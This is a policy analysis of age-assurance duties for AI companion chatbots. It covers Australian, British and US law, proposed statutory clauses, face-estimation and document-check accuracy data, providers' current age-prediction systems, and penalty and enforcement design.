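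The GUARD Act comes closest to prescribing a method. As introduced, it would bar minors only from companions, but it would make every user of an AI chatbot open an account and verify their age, even an adult asking a general-purpose chatbot for a recipe. The bill would accept sufficiently reliable checks other than government ID. But with a fine at stake for each violation, many companies would ask for ID because it is the easiest method to defend.

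Britain sets a standard for the check itself. Its Online Safety Act requires some services to use age verification or estimation to keep children from pornography and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The check must be of a kind, "and used in such a way", that it is highly effective. The Australian platforms that allowed ten or more attempts would probably have failed the requirement on use, because even a good face scan works poorly when a child can take it twelve times. Ofcom, the regulator, judges whether methods are technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It lists methods that can qualify, including photo ID matching, face estimation and checks through a bank, but sets no minimum percentage.

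Australia's own rules for chatbots use nearly the same words. Age checks under the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which cover companion chatbots, must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable", according to a March 2026 press release on Medianet. An Australian companion app that supplies sexual content therefore already has to meet a stricter standard for its age checks than TikTok does for keeping out 15-year-olds.

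The British standard is more demanding than section 63D but narrower, because it applies only to the age check. "Reasonable steps" also covers finding children's existing accounts, acting on a parent's report and stopping children from signing up again. These later steps matter a great deal for companion chatbots, since a child who passes the check with her sister's face may then reveal her age by telling the character about her Year 8 teacher.

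A drafter could also list what a court must weigh. The September draft of the digital duty of care, in the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), defined "reasonably practicable" in terms of how likely and serious the harm was, what the provider knew or ought to have known, and the available precautions. It also included cost and the effect on users' privacy, and whether either was "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. Parliament removed cost as an excuse before passing the law. Section 63D has no such list, so a provider must work out the factors from eSafety's guidance.

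### The argument over naming a method

Timing is a strong reason not to name a method in a statute. Parliament passed the Minimum Age Act in November 2024, but the final report on the government's trial of age-check technologies did not come out until August 2025. If Parliament had named a method, it would have been guessing what the trial would find. Chatbots are changing at least as fast as age checks, so a method that suits them when ministers introduce a bill may be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

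A regulator could name methods in rules and update them as technology improves, which would partly answer this objection. But regulators can be slow. eSafety committed to reviewing its guidance by June 2026, and its timeline of the scheme, updated on 21 July, lists no revised version.

Services also hold different information about their users. Facebook has decades of account data, a new companion app may have only an email address, and a talking toy has a parent's phone number. A single method would be unnecessary for some services and unworkable for others. It would also benefit the few firms that sell it, and if every service used the same face scan, a trick that fooled one would work on all of them. eSafety has avoided favouring any vendor and tells platforms they need not use the products assessed in the government's trial.

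Privacy is an argument against naming identity documents in particular as the required method. A Parliament of Australia committee report, *Issues regarding the implementation of age assurance measures*, records that inquiry witnesses worried about privacy, whether the checks work, and weak oversight. The privacy risk is greater with companion chatbots because the company may also hold users' private conversations. Character Technologies' proposed sale in bankruptcy includes such conversations. If the company had also kept each user's passport, the buyer could have linked the conversations to legal names. A law that names no method does not prevent this, since a company may still choose to collect passports. Provisions like sections 63DB and 63F are what protect users, and a law that named a method could include them too.

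Critics of open wording have a good point about uncertainty. Gascoyne and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the March rule changes and compliance report gave providers "considerably more to work with" than they had when the duty began. For the first few months, companies had to comply with a law whose practical meaning the regulator was still working out. Mallesons raises a related objection to the digital duty of care, warning that a focus on outcomes may not account for things beyond a provider's control, such as how users behave. Requiring only "reasonable" steps meets much of that objection, but leaves unclear how much deception by children a provider must anticipate.

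The most serious criticism of a "reasonable steps" duty is that companies will do as little as they can, and the early Australian record supports it. In eSafety's survey of parents in January and February 2026, two-thirds of those whose child still had an account said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked for any proof of age. Some platforms had age inference systems but chose not to use them for this purpose. Others blocked children who entered their real birth date, but only for a few hours, so a child could return the next day with a false one.

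But a named method would have prevented only some of this. Several of the platforms that eSafety criticised were already using a recognised method, facial age estimation, but they offered it to children who had already given their age as 14, or let them repeat it until they passed. A law requiring facial age estimation would have allowed both. Parliament could have prevented them by banning particular practices, such as excessive repeat attempts, without choosing a technology.

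Requiring a minimum level of accuracy has a similar weakness, because measured accuracy depends on who is tested. If 950 of every 1,000 users are adults, a check that passes everyone is right 95% of the time, so it would meet a 95% accuracy rule without stopping any children. Lawmakers would have to apply the minimum to children just under the age limit, whom face scans often misjudge, and revise it as the technology improved.

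Open wording also makes a breach slow to prove. By March 2026 eSafety had sent 23 legal notices demanding information and held 16 compliance meetings with platforms, but it said it still needed more evidence to establish a breach. Banned practices are much easier to prove. For example, an investigator can try to sign up to an app and show that it demands a passport and offers no alternative.

Critics also question who is making the rules. Under the Act, eSafety's guidelines are not legislative instruments, so Parliament cannot disallow them as it can most regulations. The guidelines do not bind courts either, so a platform could lose a case despite following them or win despite ignoring them. The Act requires an independent review within two years of the duty taking effect, and the review must consider whether the privacy protections are adequate. The review is useful, but it comes late and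 examines the scheme as a whole rather than each choice eSafety makes.

The argument continued into the next law. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses the scope and proportionality of the bill's age checks, their implications for privacy and data security, and their potential effect on access to lawful services.

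The best answer to these criticisms is for the law to leave the choice of technology open but ban the practices that have already failed. The regulator can fill in the details, and an operator that follows its guidance should have some protection if a court later disagrees with that guidance.

### A ten-person app and a global chatbot

Suppose ten people run a companion app with 60,000 users. Its terms restrict it to adults, but its only age check is a box to tick. The team can't build a system to infer age from conversations, and nobody on it has read a technical study of face scans. The team can buy an age check from a vendor, offer a bank-based alternative, limit repeat attempts and answer reports from parents. Those measures would probably satisfy a "reasonable steps" duty, but the team can't be sure, and a legal opinion might cost more than the checks.

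A named method would suit this company better than open wording, because it could simply buy the approved product. It would suit customers less well if that product were an identity check. Many adults would not hand a passport to a ten-person company that also stores their romantic role-play, and some would move to an app with no age check. Guidance describing steps that would be enough for a small service would give the company most of the certainty without forcing one method on its users.

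A company's size should affect how much it spends on monitoring and testing, but should not excuse it from checking ages. The September draft of Australia's digital duty of care would have let the minister exempt a service that Australians use only minimally, however risky it was.

A chatbot might have 300 million users, most of whom want help with work, cooking or homework, and offer companion characters as an extra. Under the definition suggested earlier, the account rule would apply only to those characters. If the law required an identity check for the whole product, the company would have to collect 300 million documents, which would give hackers a strong reason to attack it. Even a face scan that wrongly refused one adult in a hundred would turn away three million people.

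Open wording lets this company check only the people who want a companion, starting with evidence it already has, such as how long they have held an account. It also requires the company to do more. If its chatbot can discuss a user's school timetable, the company can build a system that detects that she has one, and a regulator could fairly ask why it had not. If the law merely named a face scan, the company could install the scan and ignore every later sign that a user was 13.

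The drawback of a "reasonable steps" duty is that a company can argue for years about what "reasonable" means. Bans on specific practices help most here because they leave less to argue about. If the law limits users to five attempts at an age check, a company that allows twelve has broken it.

### Sample wording for a chatbot duty

The clauses below are illustrative and do not come from any existing law. They use the age limit of 16 and the definition of a companion service proposed earlier. They cover only the account rule; a separate duty would protect under-18s on all chatbots.

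> 1. The operator of a companion service must take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts with the service, or from using it in any other way that lets the service recognise them when they return. This also applies to accounts that existed before this section took effect.
>
> 2. A court deciding whether steps are reasonable must consider them together and take into account the risk the service poses to children, what the operator knew or ought to have known about its users' ages, the methods available, the effect on users' privacy, and the operator's resources.
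>
> 3. Whatever its resources, an operator fails to take reasonable steps if it:
>    (a) relies only on the age that users declare;
>    (b) lets a user repeat an age check more often than the regulator's rules allow;
>    (c) accepts a further pass by the same method after it has reason to suspect that the user is under 16; or
>    (d) offers no practical way for anyone to report a child, or for a user to challenge a mistake.
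>
> 4. The operator must not ask for a government identity document, or use a government digital identity service, unless it also offers an alternative that is reasonable for the user concerned.
>
> 5. The operator may use information it collects or infers to establish a user's age only to apply this age limit and the legal protections for minors. It must destroy that information once it has recorded the result, the method and the date. A user's consent does not change these duties.
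>
> 6. The operator must keep a written account of its steps, its reasons for choosing them and its tests of how well they work, and give it to the regulator on request.
>
> 7. The regulator must publish guidance, review it every year and lay it before Parliament, which may reject it. An operator that follows the guidance has taken reasonable steps, unless it knew or ought to have known that those steps were failing.

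Clause 1 keeps the operative words of section 63D and the Act's coverage of existing accounts. It also extends the duty to companion chatbots that remember a child who has no account.

Clause 2 takes most of its factors from the September draft of the digital duty of care. One factor is the operator's resources, which lets a ten-person company do less monitoring than the operator of a global chatbot. The phrase "ought to have known" matters because a companion operator may have stored conversations in which users mention their age, and it should not be able to defend itself by choosing not to look.

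Clause 3 makes the worst practices in eSafety's March report breaches. A regulator could prove most of them with a few test accounts. The number of attempts belongs in rules rather than in the statute, because five may be too many or too few depending on how good the scan is. Paragraph (c) would have caught Jo, who passed the same face scan twice.

Clause 4 follows section 63DB but requires the alternative to be reasonable "for the user concerned". That wording protects a 16-year-old who has no bank account and looks young. It will add to operators' costs, as they may have to provide human review for the small number of users for whom every automatic check fails.

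Clause 5 is stricter than section 63F. It covers what an operator infers as well as what it collects, so a label marking a user as probably 14 could not end up in an advertising profile. The operator could still use the age-check result to give a 17-year-old the protections that the separate duty requires. The clause also drops Australia's consent exception, because a user eager to return to a character will agree to almost anything on the screen, and consent at that moment protects very little.

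Clause 6 gives the regulator an account to examine before it starts demanding information, and lets the operator show that it had reasons for its choices. The account should describe systems rather than individuals, as eSafety's guidance recommends. For an operator with ten staff, a few pages and the results of a monthly test would be enough.

Clause 7 addresses the uncertainty that platforms faced in the first months of the Australian scheme. Because following the guidance would have legal effect, the clause lets Parliament reject it, a power Parliament does not have over eSafety's guidelines. The exception at the end stops an operator from relying on the guidance once its own tests or repeated reports from parents have shown that children are getting through. A drafter who worries that this protection would let operators off too easily could make following the guidance evidence of reasonable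 steps, but not conclusive proof.

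## How a chatbot provider can check age

A law that does not specify a technology leaves the choice to the operator, and most operators would combine several methods in the kind of "waterfall" that eSafety recommends to social media platforms.

Much of what is known about these methods comes from a trial that the Australian Government commissioned before its social media rule took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, assessed products from 48 vendors. The main finding of its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) was that Australia can check ages "privately, efficiently and effectively". The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* presented this as evidence that the technology protects young people. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, called the phrase aspirational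 in *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* and pointed to "significant gaps and margins of error". The критics' argument is stronger where the limit is 16, because some methods performed poorly at that age and the trial assessed others without running them.

### What a provider can learn without asking for proof

The check starts when a new user types a birth date. Keeping that date is useful even if the provider refuses the user, because the provider can then send a child who returns with a different date straight to a stronger check. Meta does something similar on Instagram, where a user who tries to change a birth date may have to pass a face scan.

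The user's phone may also supply an age, through the kind of signal that California will require, and parents have often already entered the age when setting up a child's phone. A signal that the user is a child deserves a lot of weight, and much more than a signal that the user is an adult, because few people register an adult as a 12-year-old, while a boy using his mother's old phone may still be registered under her age. The provider may receive no signal when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser.

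The provider can then infer age from what it knows about the account. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* (2025), a vendor finds a fact about a person, confirms that it belongs to the right person and draws a conclusion about age. Being on the Australian electoral roll or having a credit card implies that the person is an adult. In its examples, the Scheme rates a preteen's slang as a "low confidence" signal.

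Nobody measured how often these inferences are wrong. The Scheme reviewed nine vendors' documents and interviewed them, but it didn't run their products or test their accuracy on real or artificial data. One vendor had a sensible design that tracked how users typed, moved around a site and asked for help, and sent those who behaved like preteens to a stronger check.

Age inference is more useful for confirming that users are adults than for identifying children near the age limit of 16. Many signs of age, such as voting and credit, change at 18 rather than 16. School records would help, but a companion app has no access to them, and a user's school year gives only a rough age because a Year 9 class contains children aged 13 to 15. The provider can reasonably skip further checks for users with strong evidence of adulthood, but it should check anyone who appears to be a child.

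### Face estimation near the age limit

If a user's age is still uncertain, the provider usually asks for a selfie or short video. Software compares the face with patterns it has learned from faces of known age, then returns an estimated age or a yes or no on whether the user is old enough. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports that this typically takes 40 seconds or less. Most vendors deleted the image afterwards or processed it on the user's device.

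The best systems in the trial were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, which matters most near the age limit. The table gives the combined results of six vendors whose software checked whether each person was at least 16.

| True age | Wrongly passed | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | |
| 13 | 38% | |
| 14 | 59% | |
| 15 | 73% | |
| 16 | | 14% |
| 17 | | 9% |
| 18 | | 2% |
| 19 | | 6% |
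| 20 | | 4% |
| 21 or over | | 1% |

At a limit of 16, nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed, while only 14% of 16-year-olds failed. The gap would be smaller if the software overestimated and underestimated ages equally, so these systems probably tend to overestimate teenagers' ages. This also happened at a limit of 13, where 45% of 10-year-olds passed.

The figures are rough. The Scheme left out two vendors that did consistently badly at this limit, which makes the overall results look better. Only 374 of the tests involved 15-year-olds. The text beside the original table also gives lower refusal rates, 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at age 17.

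Vendors allow for errors in age estimates by adding a buffer. A service with a limit of 16 accepts a user on the scan alone only if the software estimates her age as well above 16, and sends everyone with an estimate near the limit to another method. Across the trial's vendors, wrong passes became rare only once the pass mark reached about 19 or 20 for a limit of 16, and 21 or 22 for a limit of 18.

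With a buffer, face estimation is mainly useful for clearing adults. Most 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law allows to use the service, will fall inside the buffer and have to prove their age some other way. The Scheme called it "a fundamental misunderstanding" to expect face estimation to enforce an exact age without accepting some errors or adding a buffer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested many more algorithms, using about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). Results updated to August 2025 include the share of 14- to 17-year-olds each algorithm estimated to be 25 or older. On the immigration-office photographs, this share ranged from about 0.2% of boys for one algorithm to more than a third of girls for another,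 so the choice of vendor can matter more than the choice of method.

Accuracy also depends on the photograph. One algorithm's average error for people aged 18 to 24 was 2.8 years on arrest photographs and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Algorithms generally did worse on border photographs, which officers take with a webcam, than on office photographs of similar people. A teenager's selfie in a dark bedroom is probably more like the webcam picture. NIST also didn't test disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to fool the software, which a provider will encounter.

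Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that Yoti had the lowest average error in the NIST results for 13- to 16-year-olds, the group that matters most to a child safety rule. Yoti's chief executive put its error at about 2.06 years and the tenth-best vendor's at 3.86 years.

In the results from Hanaoka and colleagues, 30 of 33 algorithms misjudged girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older more often than boys of the same age. Yoti's newest entry made this error for 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. A provider that tested its check mainly on boys would therefore overestimate how well the check protected girls.

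The trial found an average error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. The Scheme judged this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, a test from American employment law that allows gaps of up to about 20% between groups. But an average error does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Scheme also saw more wrong passes among people with darker skin, which would mean that an age limit protects children with darker skin less. The darkest group accounted for only about a tenth of the tests, and the samples of First Nations people were too small to show whether the systems worked equally well for them.

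These gaps are shrinking. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results had lower average errors and smaller differences between groups. A provider that chose its vendor in 2025 should review that choice.

### Documents, banks and appeals

A user who falls inside the buffer can photograph an identity document. The software checks that the document looks genuine, reads the birth date and compares the photo on it with a selfie, so that a boy can't use his brother's passport. The user can instead log in to a bank, which confirms that she is old enough without sharing her other details.

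These checks are more accurate than face estimation near the age limit, but they still make mistakes. In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C Age Verification*, people recruited to try the systems as ordinary customers got a correct result 97.05% of the time. The best systems wrongly passed 2.95% of underage users and wrongly refused 3.07% of eligible ones. Several vendors could not check whether someone had reported a document lost or stolen.

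The weakness of these checks is that they don't cover everyone. The Scheme found that vendors have little reliable data on children, and suggested that governments might let vendors check school or health records without revealing who was asking. Until then, a vendor may have no record to check for a 16-year-old without a passport or a suitable bank account. Adults in remote communities can face the same problem.

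A minority of vendors also kept too much, storing full documents or biometric data on every user in case a regulator or coroner later asked for them. An outside age-check company should handle the document and send the operator only the result, so that legal names stay separate from companion app conversations. Of the trial's 24 verification vendors, 18 already returned only a yes or no.

By the time someone appeals, they have usually failed more than one automatic check, so an appeal should accept a different kind of evidence. Some vendors in the trial accepted community-issued records or let people prove their identity in person, and a human reviewer could do the same for a 16-year-old who looks 14. The operator should also keep a blocked user's conversations until the appeal ends, so that an adult mistaken for a child doesn't lose them.

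### A hypothetical service with a million users

The trial did not test these steps together. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F Successive Validation* (2025), assessors tested some of the components separately and judged the combination mostly from documents and interviews.

Suppose a companion service has 1,000,000 users, and 150,000 of them (15%) are under the age limit of 16. If its age-inference system catches 90% of the children and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it flags 135,000 children and misses 15,000. It also flags 85,000 people who are old enough, who make up 39% of all flagged users.

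The share of flags that are mistakes depends heavily on the proportion of children among the users. If only 1% of users are under 16, the same system catches 9,000 of the 10,000 children but also flags 99,000 older users. About 92% of its flags are then mistakes, even though the software's error rates haven't changed. If nearly all of an operator's users are adults, most of the people it challenges will be adults too, so a flag should lead to a check and not to the immediate loss of an account.

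The 90% and 10% are invented, because nobody has published measured rates for inference on a companion service. Face scans do have measured rates, from the trial. Suppose the 150,000 children are evenly split among ages 13, 14 and 15, and the other 850,000 users include 50,000 aged 16, 50,000 aged 17 and 750,000 aged 21 or over. If every user took a face scan with a pass mark of 16, the trial's rates imply that it would stop about 64,500 children and miss about 85,500. It would also wrongly refuse about 22,000 users aged 16 or over, about a quarter of all refusals. If only 1% of users were under 16, that share would rise to about 86%.

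A provider is more likely to scan only the users whom inference has flagged. The table compares three ways of handling those 220,000 people, assuming that everyone completes the check and that the two methods' errors are unrelated.

| What happens to flagged users | Under-16s who keep access | Users aged 16 or over who lose it |
|---|---|---|
| They lose access at once | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| They take a face scan with a pass mark of 16 | About 92,000 | About 2,200 |
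| They take a document check as good as the trial's best | About 19,000 | About 2,600 |

The face scan restores access for almost all the older users whom inference had wrongly flagged, but also for more than half of the children it had caught. Adding a second step weakens an age check if that step can overrule the first and is worse at recognising children. The operator would appear more careful because it used two methods, but it would admit about six times as many children as it did with inference alone.

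Document checks avoid this problem, but they mean asking 220,000 people for documents, and some would leave. A reasonable compromise is a much higher pass mark on the face scan, such as an estimated age of 25. Regula's algorithm, among the best in NIST's tests, estimated that 0.3% of boys and 1.2% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or older. At those rates, about 1,000 of the 135,000 flagged children would get through. Most flagged users in their thirties or older could clear themselves with a selfie, and only those who looked younger than 25 would need a document.

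The real results would probably be worse than the table suggests. A 15-year-old who looks and writes like an adult may defeat both inference and the scan, so the errors of the two checks are related. The Scheme also warns against comparing accuracy across methods, since it tested different people in different ways. But a provider can run the same calculation on its own figures, and a regulator should ask it for the share of known children who end up with access and the share of older users who lose it.

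### Reading conversations for signs of age

A companion app cannot infer a user's age from a network of friends, as a social media company can, but it has an unusually detailed record of what the user thinks about, often including school, parents, health and sex.

Some of a user's chat history can be very strong evidence of age. A user who mentions a maths test on Friday and her 14th birthday party has more or less told the company her age. Having the chatbot ask would be a bad idea, even though a child might answer a favourite character more honestly than a sign-up form, because it would use the child's trust in the character to collect information for the company.

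A user's style and vocabulary are much weaker evidence of age than an explicit statement of it. In 2006 Jonathan Schler and colleagues trained software to guess bloggers' ages from their writing, and it could tell teenagers from people in their mid-twenties about 87% of the time. But they had left out writers aged 18 to 22 to make the groups easier to separate. A chatbot provider has to distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, or a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. People that close in age write in much the same way, so even modern language models, which analyze text far better than the 2006 software did, will find few differences between them.

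Software that estimates age from a user's messages can also mistake an adult for a child. An adult may play a student in a fantasy school, draft a novel in a 13-year-old's voice, ask for help with a Year 9 lesson plan or let a child use the account for homework. People who are learning English or who have an intellectual disability may write in a way that the software classifies as young. The software can mistake a child for an adult too, since a boy who wants a romantic character to take him seriously may say that he is 22 and describe an office job. These mistakes will be common on companion apps, where role-play is much of the product.

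To estimate age from conversations, the provider also has to analyse the most private things its users write. An adult who tells a character about abuse she suffered at 12 might find that a classifier has flagged her as a possible child, and she might reasonably stop talking about it. Teenagers will learn which words trigger a check and avoid them. That would make the signal less useful over time, and it might also keep some of them from mentioning a school problem they need help with.

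A provider can limit this intrusion by starting with evidence other than message content, such as the device signal, the age of the account and the hours when the user is active. If it scans messages, the software can look for direct statements of age or school year, produce only a "check this user" result and store no extracts. The software should also run on the company's own systems, so that nobody outside receives the conversations. One remark should rarely be enough to flag a user. Several consistent statements over a few weeks, outside any obvious story, are much harder to explain as fiction.

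### What providers do now

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The company uses it to identify accounts that probably belong to under-18s. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI doesn't list the text of conversations as a signal, though "usage patterns" could include it.

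Android Authority reports that when the system can't tell a user's age, it treats them as under 18. They can still use ChatGPT, but with extra safeguards. An adult who objects can send a selfie to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that in Italy, Persona may also ask for a government document. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives a birth date or estimated age but not the image. OpenAI doesn't need the birth date, since confirmation that the user is over 18 would be enough to remove the safeguards.

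This arrangement suits a design duty, under which wrongly flagging an adult does little harm, so OpenAI can flag many adults to catch more teenagers. The selfie is the weak point because, as in the worked example, if Persona set its pass mark close to 18, many 17-year-olds could use the appeal meant for adults to remove their own protections.

Character.AI had a harder problem because it was closing open-ended chat to all under-18s. When it announced the change in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a new age-assurance system would place users in age brackets. According to a report reposted by TechYes, the company built its own model, which used the kinds of characters a user chose to talk to. This signal is specific to companion apps and substitutes for the friend connections they lack. Using it is less intrusive than reading messages, but it can misjudge age because many adults like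 anime characters and many 15-year-olds pick characters meant for adults.

PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the model also drew on login details, activity on the site and data from other companies. Adults whom it mistook for minors could verify their age through Persona, which kept documents for a week and did not share them with Character.AI. *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users* (Çelebi, 2025) describes face checks as a further step if the earlier ones proved insufficient. During the phase-out, the company moved anyone it had flagged to its teenage version, so an adult flagged by mistake lost only some features at first. After 25 November, such an adult lost the chat itself, the main reason for using the app, so the model's accuracy became much more important.

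Anthropic allows only adults to use its assistant, Claude, and asks users to confirm their age at sign-up. In December 2025, it described software that flags conversations in which users say they are under 18. The company then reviews the account and closes it if it confirms the user is a minor. It said it was also developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

Google has more data for estimating age than any companion start-up. In mid-2025 it began testing a model in the United States that estimates whether a signed-in user is under 18 from account activity, such as searches and the kinds of YouTube videos the person watches. Adults who are wrongly flagged can prove their age with a document or a selfie. A company with years of search history can do this without reading chatbot conversations, but a small companion app would have to buy similar data, which would mean telling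 a data broker who its users are. For that app, combining a device signal, a selfie check with a high pass mark, and a bank or document check for the remaining users would be less intrusive and easier to defend to a regulator.

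## Setting the start date, the fines and the regulator's powers

The operator of a companion app needs time to set up a system that combines a device signal, a selfie check and a document check. It has to choose vendors, test their products on its own users and decide what to do about children already using the app. The start date determines how long the operator has for this work, and the likely consequences of a breach influence how seriously it takes the task.

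### How Australia used its transition year

The government and eSafety spent most of 2025 settling what the duty meant. eSafety started looking for people to consult in May, five months after Royal Assent, and advised the minister on draft rules on 19 June. The minister made the rules on excluded services on 30 July, and the technology trial's final report followed on 1 August. eSafety released its guidance on reasonable steps on 16 September, 85 days before the duty began. On 5 November it released lists of the services it considered covered and not covered, which left a company that had misjudged its own position 35 days to prepare.

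The order of the steps was sensible, since the guidance drew on the trial and platforms needed the rules to know whether the guidance applied to them. But the Act's deadline ran from its commencement, so any delay by officials left companies less time to prepare. If the guidance had been three months late, it would have appeared after the duty had started.

On the first day, eSafety announced in *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age* that it was moving from preparation to enforcement, and accepted that checking accounts fairly, with reviews and appeals, might take days or even weeks. Platforms had cut off access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts by mid-December, which suggests that 85 days was enough for large companies to deal with the easiest accounts to find. The faults that eSafety reported in March, such as repeat attempts and parents' reports that had no effect,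 were in the systems meant to catch the remaining under-16s.

A chatbot law could avoid the timing problem by starting the duty six months after the regulator publishes its guidance. It would also need an outer limit, perhaps 18 months after Assent, so that a slow regulator couldn't postpone the duty indefinitely.

### How much time a chatbot provider needs

New York's law on chatbot features gives companies 65 days to comply, from the governor's signature on 28 October 2026 to 1 January 2027. Australian platforms had longer after the guidance, though companies in New York could read the bill before she signed it. Companies can also give every user the children's version until the age checks are ready. A rule that bars minors from having accounts has no such fallback, so it needs a longer transition.

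New York's deadline is still tight for changes to the chatbot itself. An app has to stop its characters from claiming to have feelings and test this in long conversations as well as short ones, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. A small company that rents its model can rewrite its instructions to the model in an afternoon, but may have to wait for the model's developer if they don't work. California's Adam's Law allows nearly ten months for most of its duties.

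An account rule creates a different bottleneck because existing users have to be checked. At the hypothetical companion service with a million users, the age-inference system flagged 220,000 people for checking. If one in 20 of them needed a human reviewer, ten reviewers handling 40 cases a day each would take about 28 working days to clear the 11,000 cases, and many of the people waiting would be adults. A provider should therefore start checking existing users well before the deadline, which it can do only if it already knows what the regulator will accept.

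Children who do have to leave also need time. Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for under-18s in 27 days, but it already had a separate service for teenagers and an age model under development. A law could give existing underage users a month of reduced access after the start date, if the operator has stopped admitting new ones.

### Working out the maximum fine

Australian news reports have given at least four figures for the maximum fine under the minimum-age law. They differ because the Act sets the fine in penalty units, a standard amount that Australian federal law uses for fines and that rises with inflation. Section 63D sets the fine at 30,000 units, but a court can order a corporation to pay up to five times that, or 150,000 units. Pinsent Masons' *Australian government looks to double down on enforcement* equates 30,000 units with A$49.5 million, which is the value of 150,000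 units.

| Period | Units for a corporation | Value of one unit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2025 | 150,000 | A$330 | A$49.5 million |
| From July 2026 | 150,000 | A$364 | A$54.6 million |
| After the 2026 amendment | 300,000 | A$364 | A$109.2 million |

The fourth figure, A$99 million, is the doubled number of penalty units multiplied by the unit's old value. The government used it to announce the increase in June 2026, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. It went out of date in July, when the unit's value rose. News agencies were still printing old figures in November. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) gave A$99 million, and an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media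 ban for children* (2026) gave A$49.5 million.

The lowest maximum, A$49.5 million, may still matter in court because a penalty increase does not normally apply to earlier conduct. A platform that broke the law only in early 2026 would face that maximum. If its failure continued after the amendment took effect, the higher maximum would apply to the later conduct.

Penalty units suit a law that Parliament may not revisit for years. New York's limit of $25,000 per violation is fixed in dollars, so inflation will reduce its real value until the state legislature changes it.

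### Fixed caps, fines per violation and shares of revenue

A fixed cap on fines affects large and small companies differently. Suppose a small companion app earns A$4 million a year and has let in 500 children under 16, while a large AI developer earns A$40 billion a year and has let 200,000 children under 16 use its companion characters. The table shows the most each could pay under four kinds of penalty.

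| Maximum penalty | Small companion app | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of A$109.2 million | 27 times its annual revenue | About one day's revenue |
| A$25,000 for each child | A$12.5 million, or three years' revenue | A$5 billion, or an eighth of a year's revenue |
| 5% of global revenue | A$200,000 | A$2 billion |
| Fixed cap or 5%, whichever is greater | A$109.2 million | A$2 billion |

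These are maximums, and a court would normally order less. But a large company deciding how much to spend on age checks will compare the cost with the maximum fine, and a fine worth one day's revenue gives it little reason to spend more. Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young made this objection when the government proposed to double the fine, saying that big companies would treat it as a cost of doing business and that the law should affect their business model instead, according to Garbutt-Young in *Anika Wells pushes tougher under-16 social media ban*.

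The increase brought the fine only partly into line with competition and consumer law, although the government argued that it had done so. Angus and Parker point out in *Australia's social media ban has an enforcement problem* that competition, consumer and privacy law also let a court base the fine on a company's turnover. A 2024 review of the Online Safety Act had recommended the same approach, giving 5% of global turnover as an example, but the minimum-age amendment left it out. The Digital Duty of Care Act does include a 5% alternative. A very large company could therefore face a far bigger fine for an unsafe design than for letting children in, even though a legislature that sets an age limit presumably regards both failures as serious.

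Fines per violation increase with the harm, but the law has to define a violation. The small app in the example would owe at most three years' revenue if the law counts each child, but counting each conversation could raise the theoretical maximum to many times the company's value, and a judge would have to choose a number with little help from the statute. Counting children also fits a "reasonable steps" duty poorly, because a provider breaches that duty by having inadequate systems, not by admitting a particular child.

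Of these, the greater of a fixed sum and a share of global revenue is the best for large developers under a chatbot law. The fixed sum should be much lower than Australia's, because few small companion apps could pay even a tenth of it, and a judge would get very little guidance on what a small operator should pay from a fine that none of them can pay. Character Technologies' proposed buyer offered $32 million for the app and its data, less than half of Australia's current maximum of about US$76 million.

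Court orders work better than fines against a company with little money. A court could bar the operator from offering open-ended chat to users whose age it had not checked, and keep the ban in place until an independent tester approved its age-checking system. The operator would lose revenue every day it delayed, and children would get some protection immediately. The order could also bind a company that bought the app, if the law allowed it.

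### Powers to obtain evidence

Before 2026, eSafety could demand information from platforms about the minimum age, but it depended heavily on their own accounts of what they had done. Garbutt-Young reports that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, complained of "thin scaffolding". The amendment that doubled the fine also lets her demand documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, reports that these could include board minutes and internal emails. If an email showed that a company had rejected a limit on repeat attempts because it would reduce sign-ups, the company would find it very hard to argue that unlimited attempts were reasonable.

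The amendment also lets eSafety demand evidence from third parties, such as age-check vendors and app stores, so it can find out whether a vendor warned a platform that its pass mark was too low. It doubles the penalty for ignoring a notice. *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Bloomberg interview with the minister, says the commissioner can question current and former employees.

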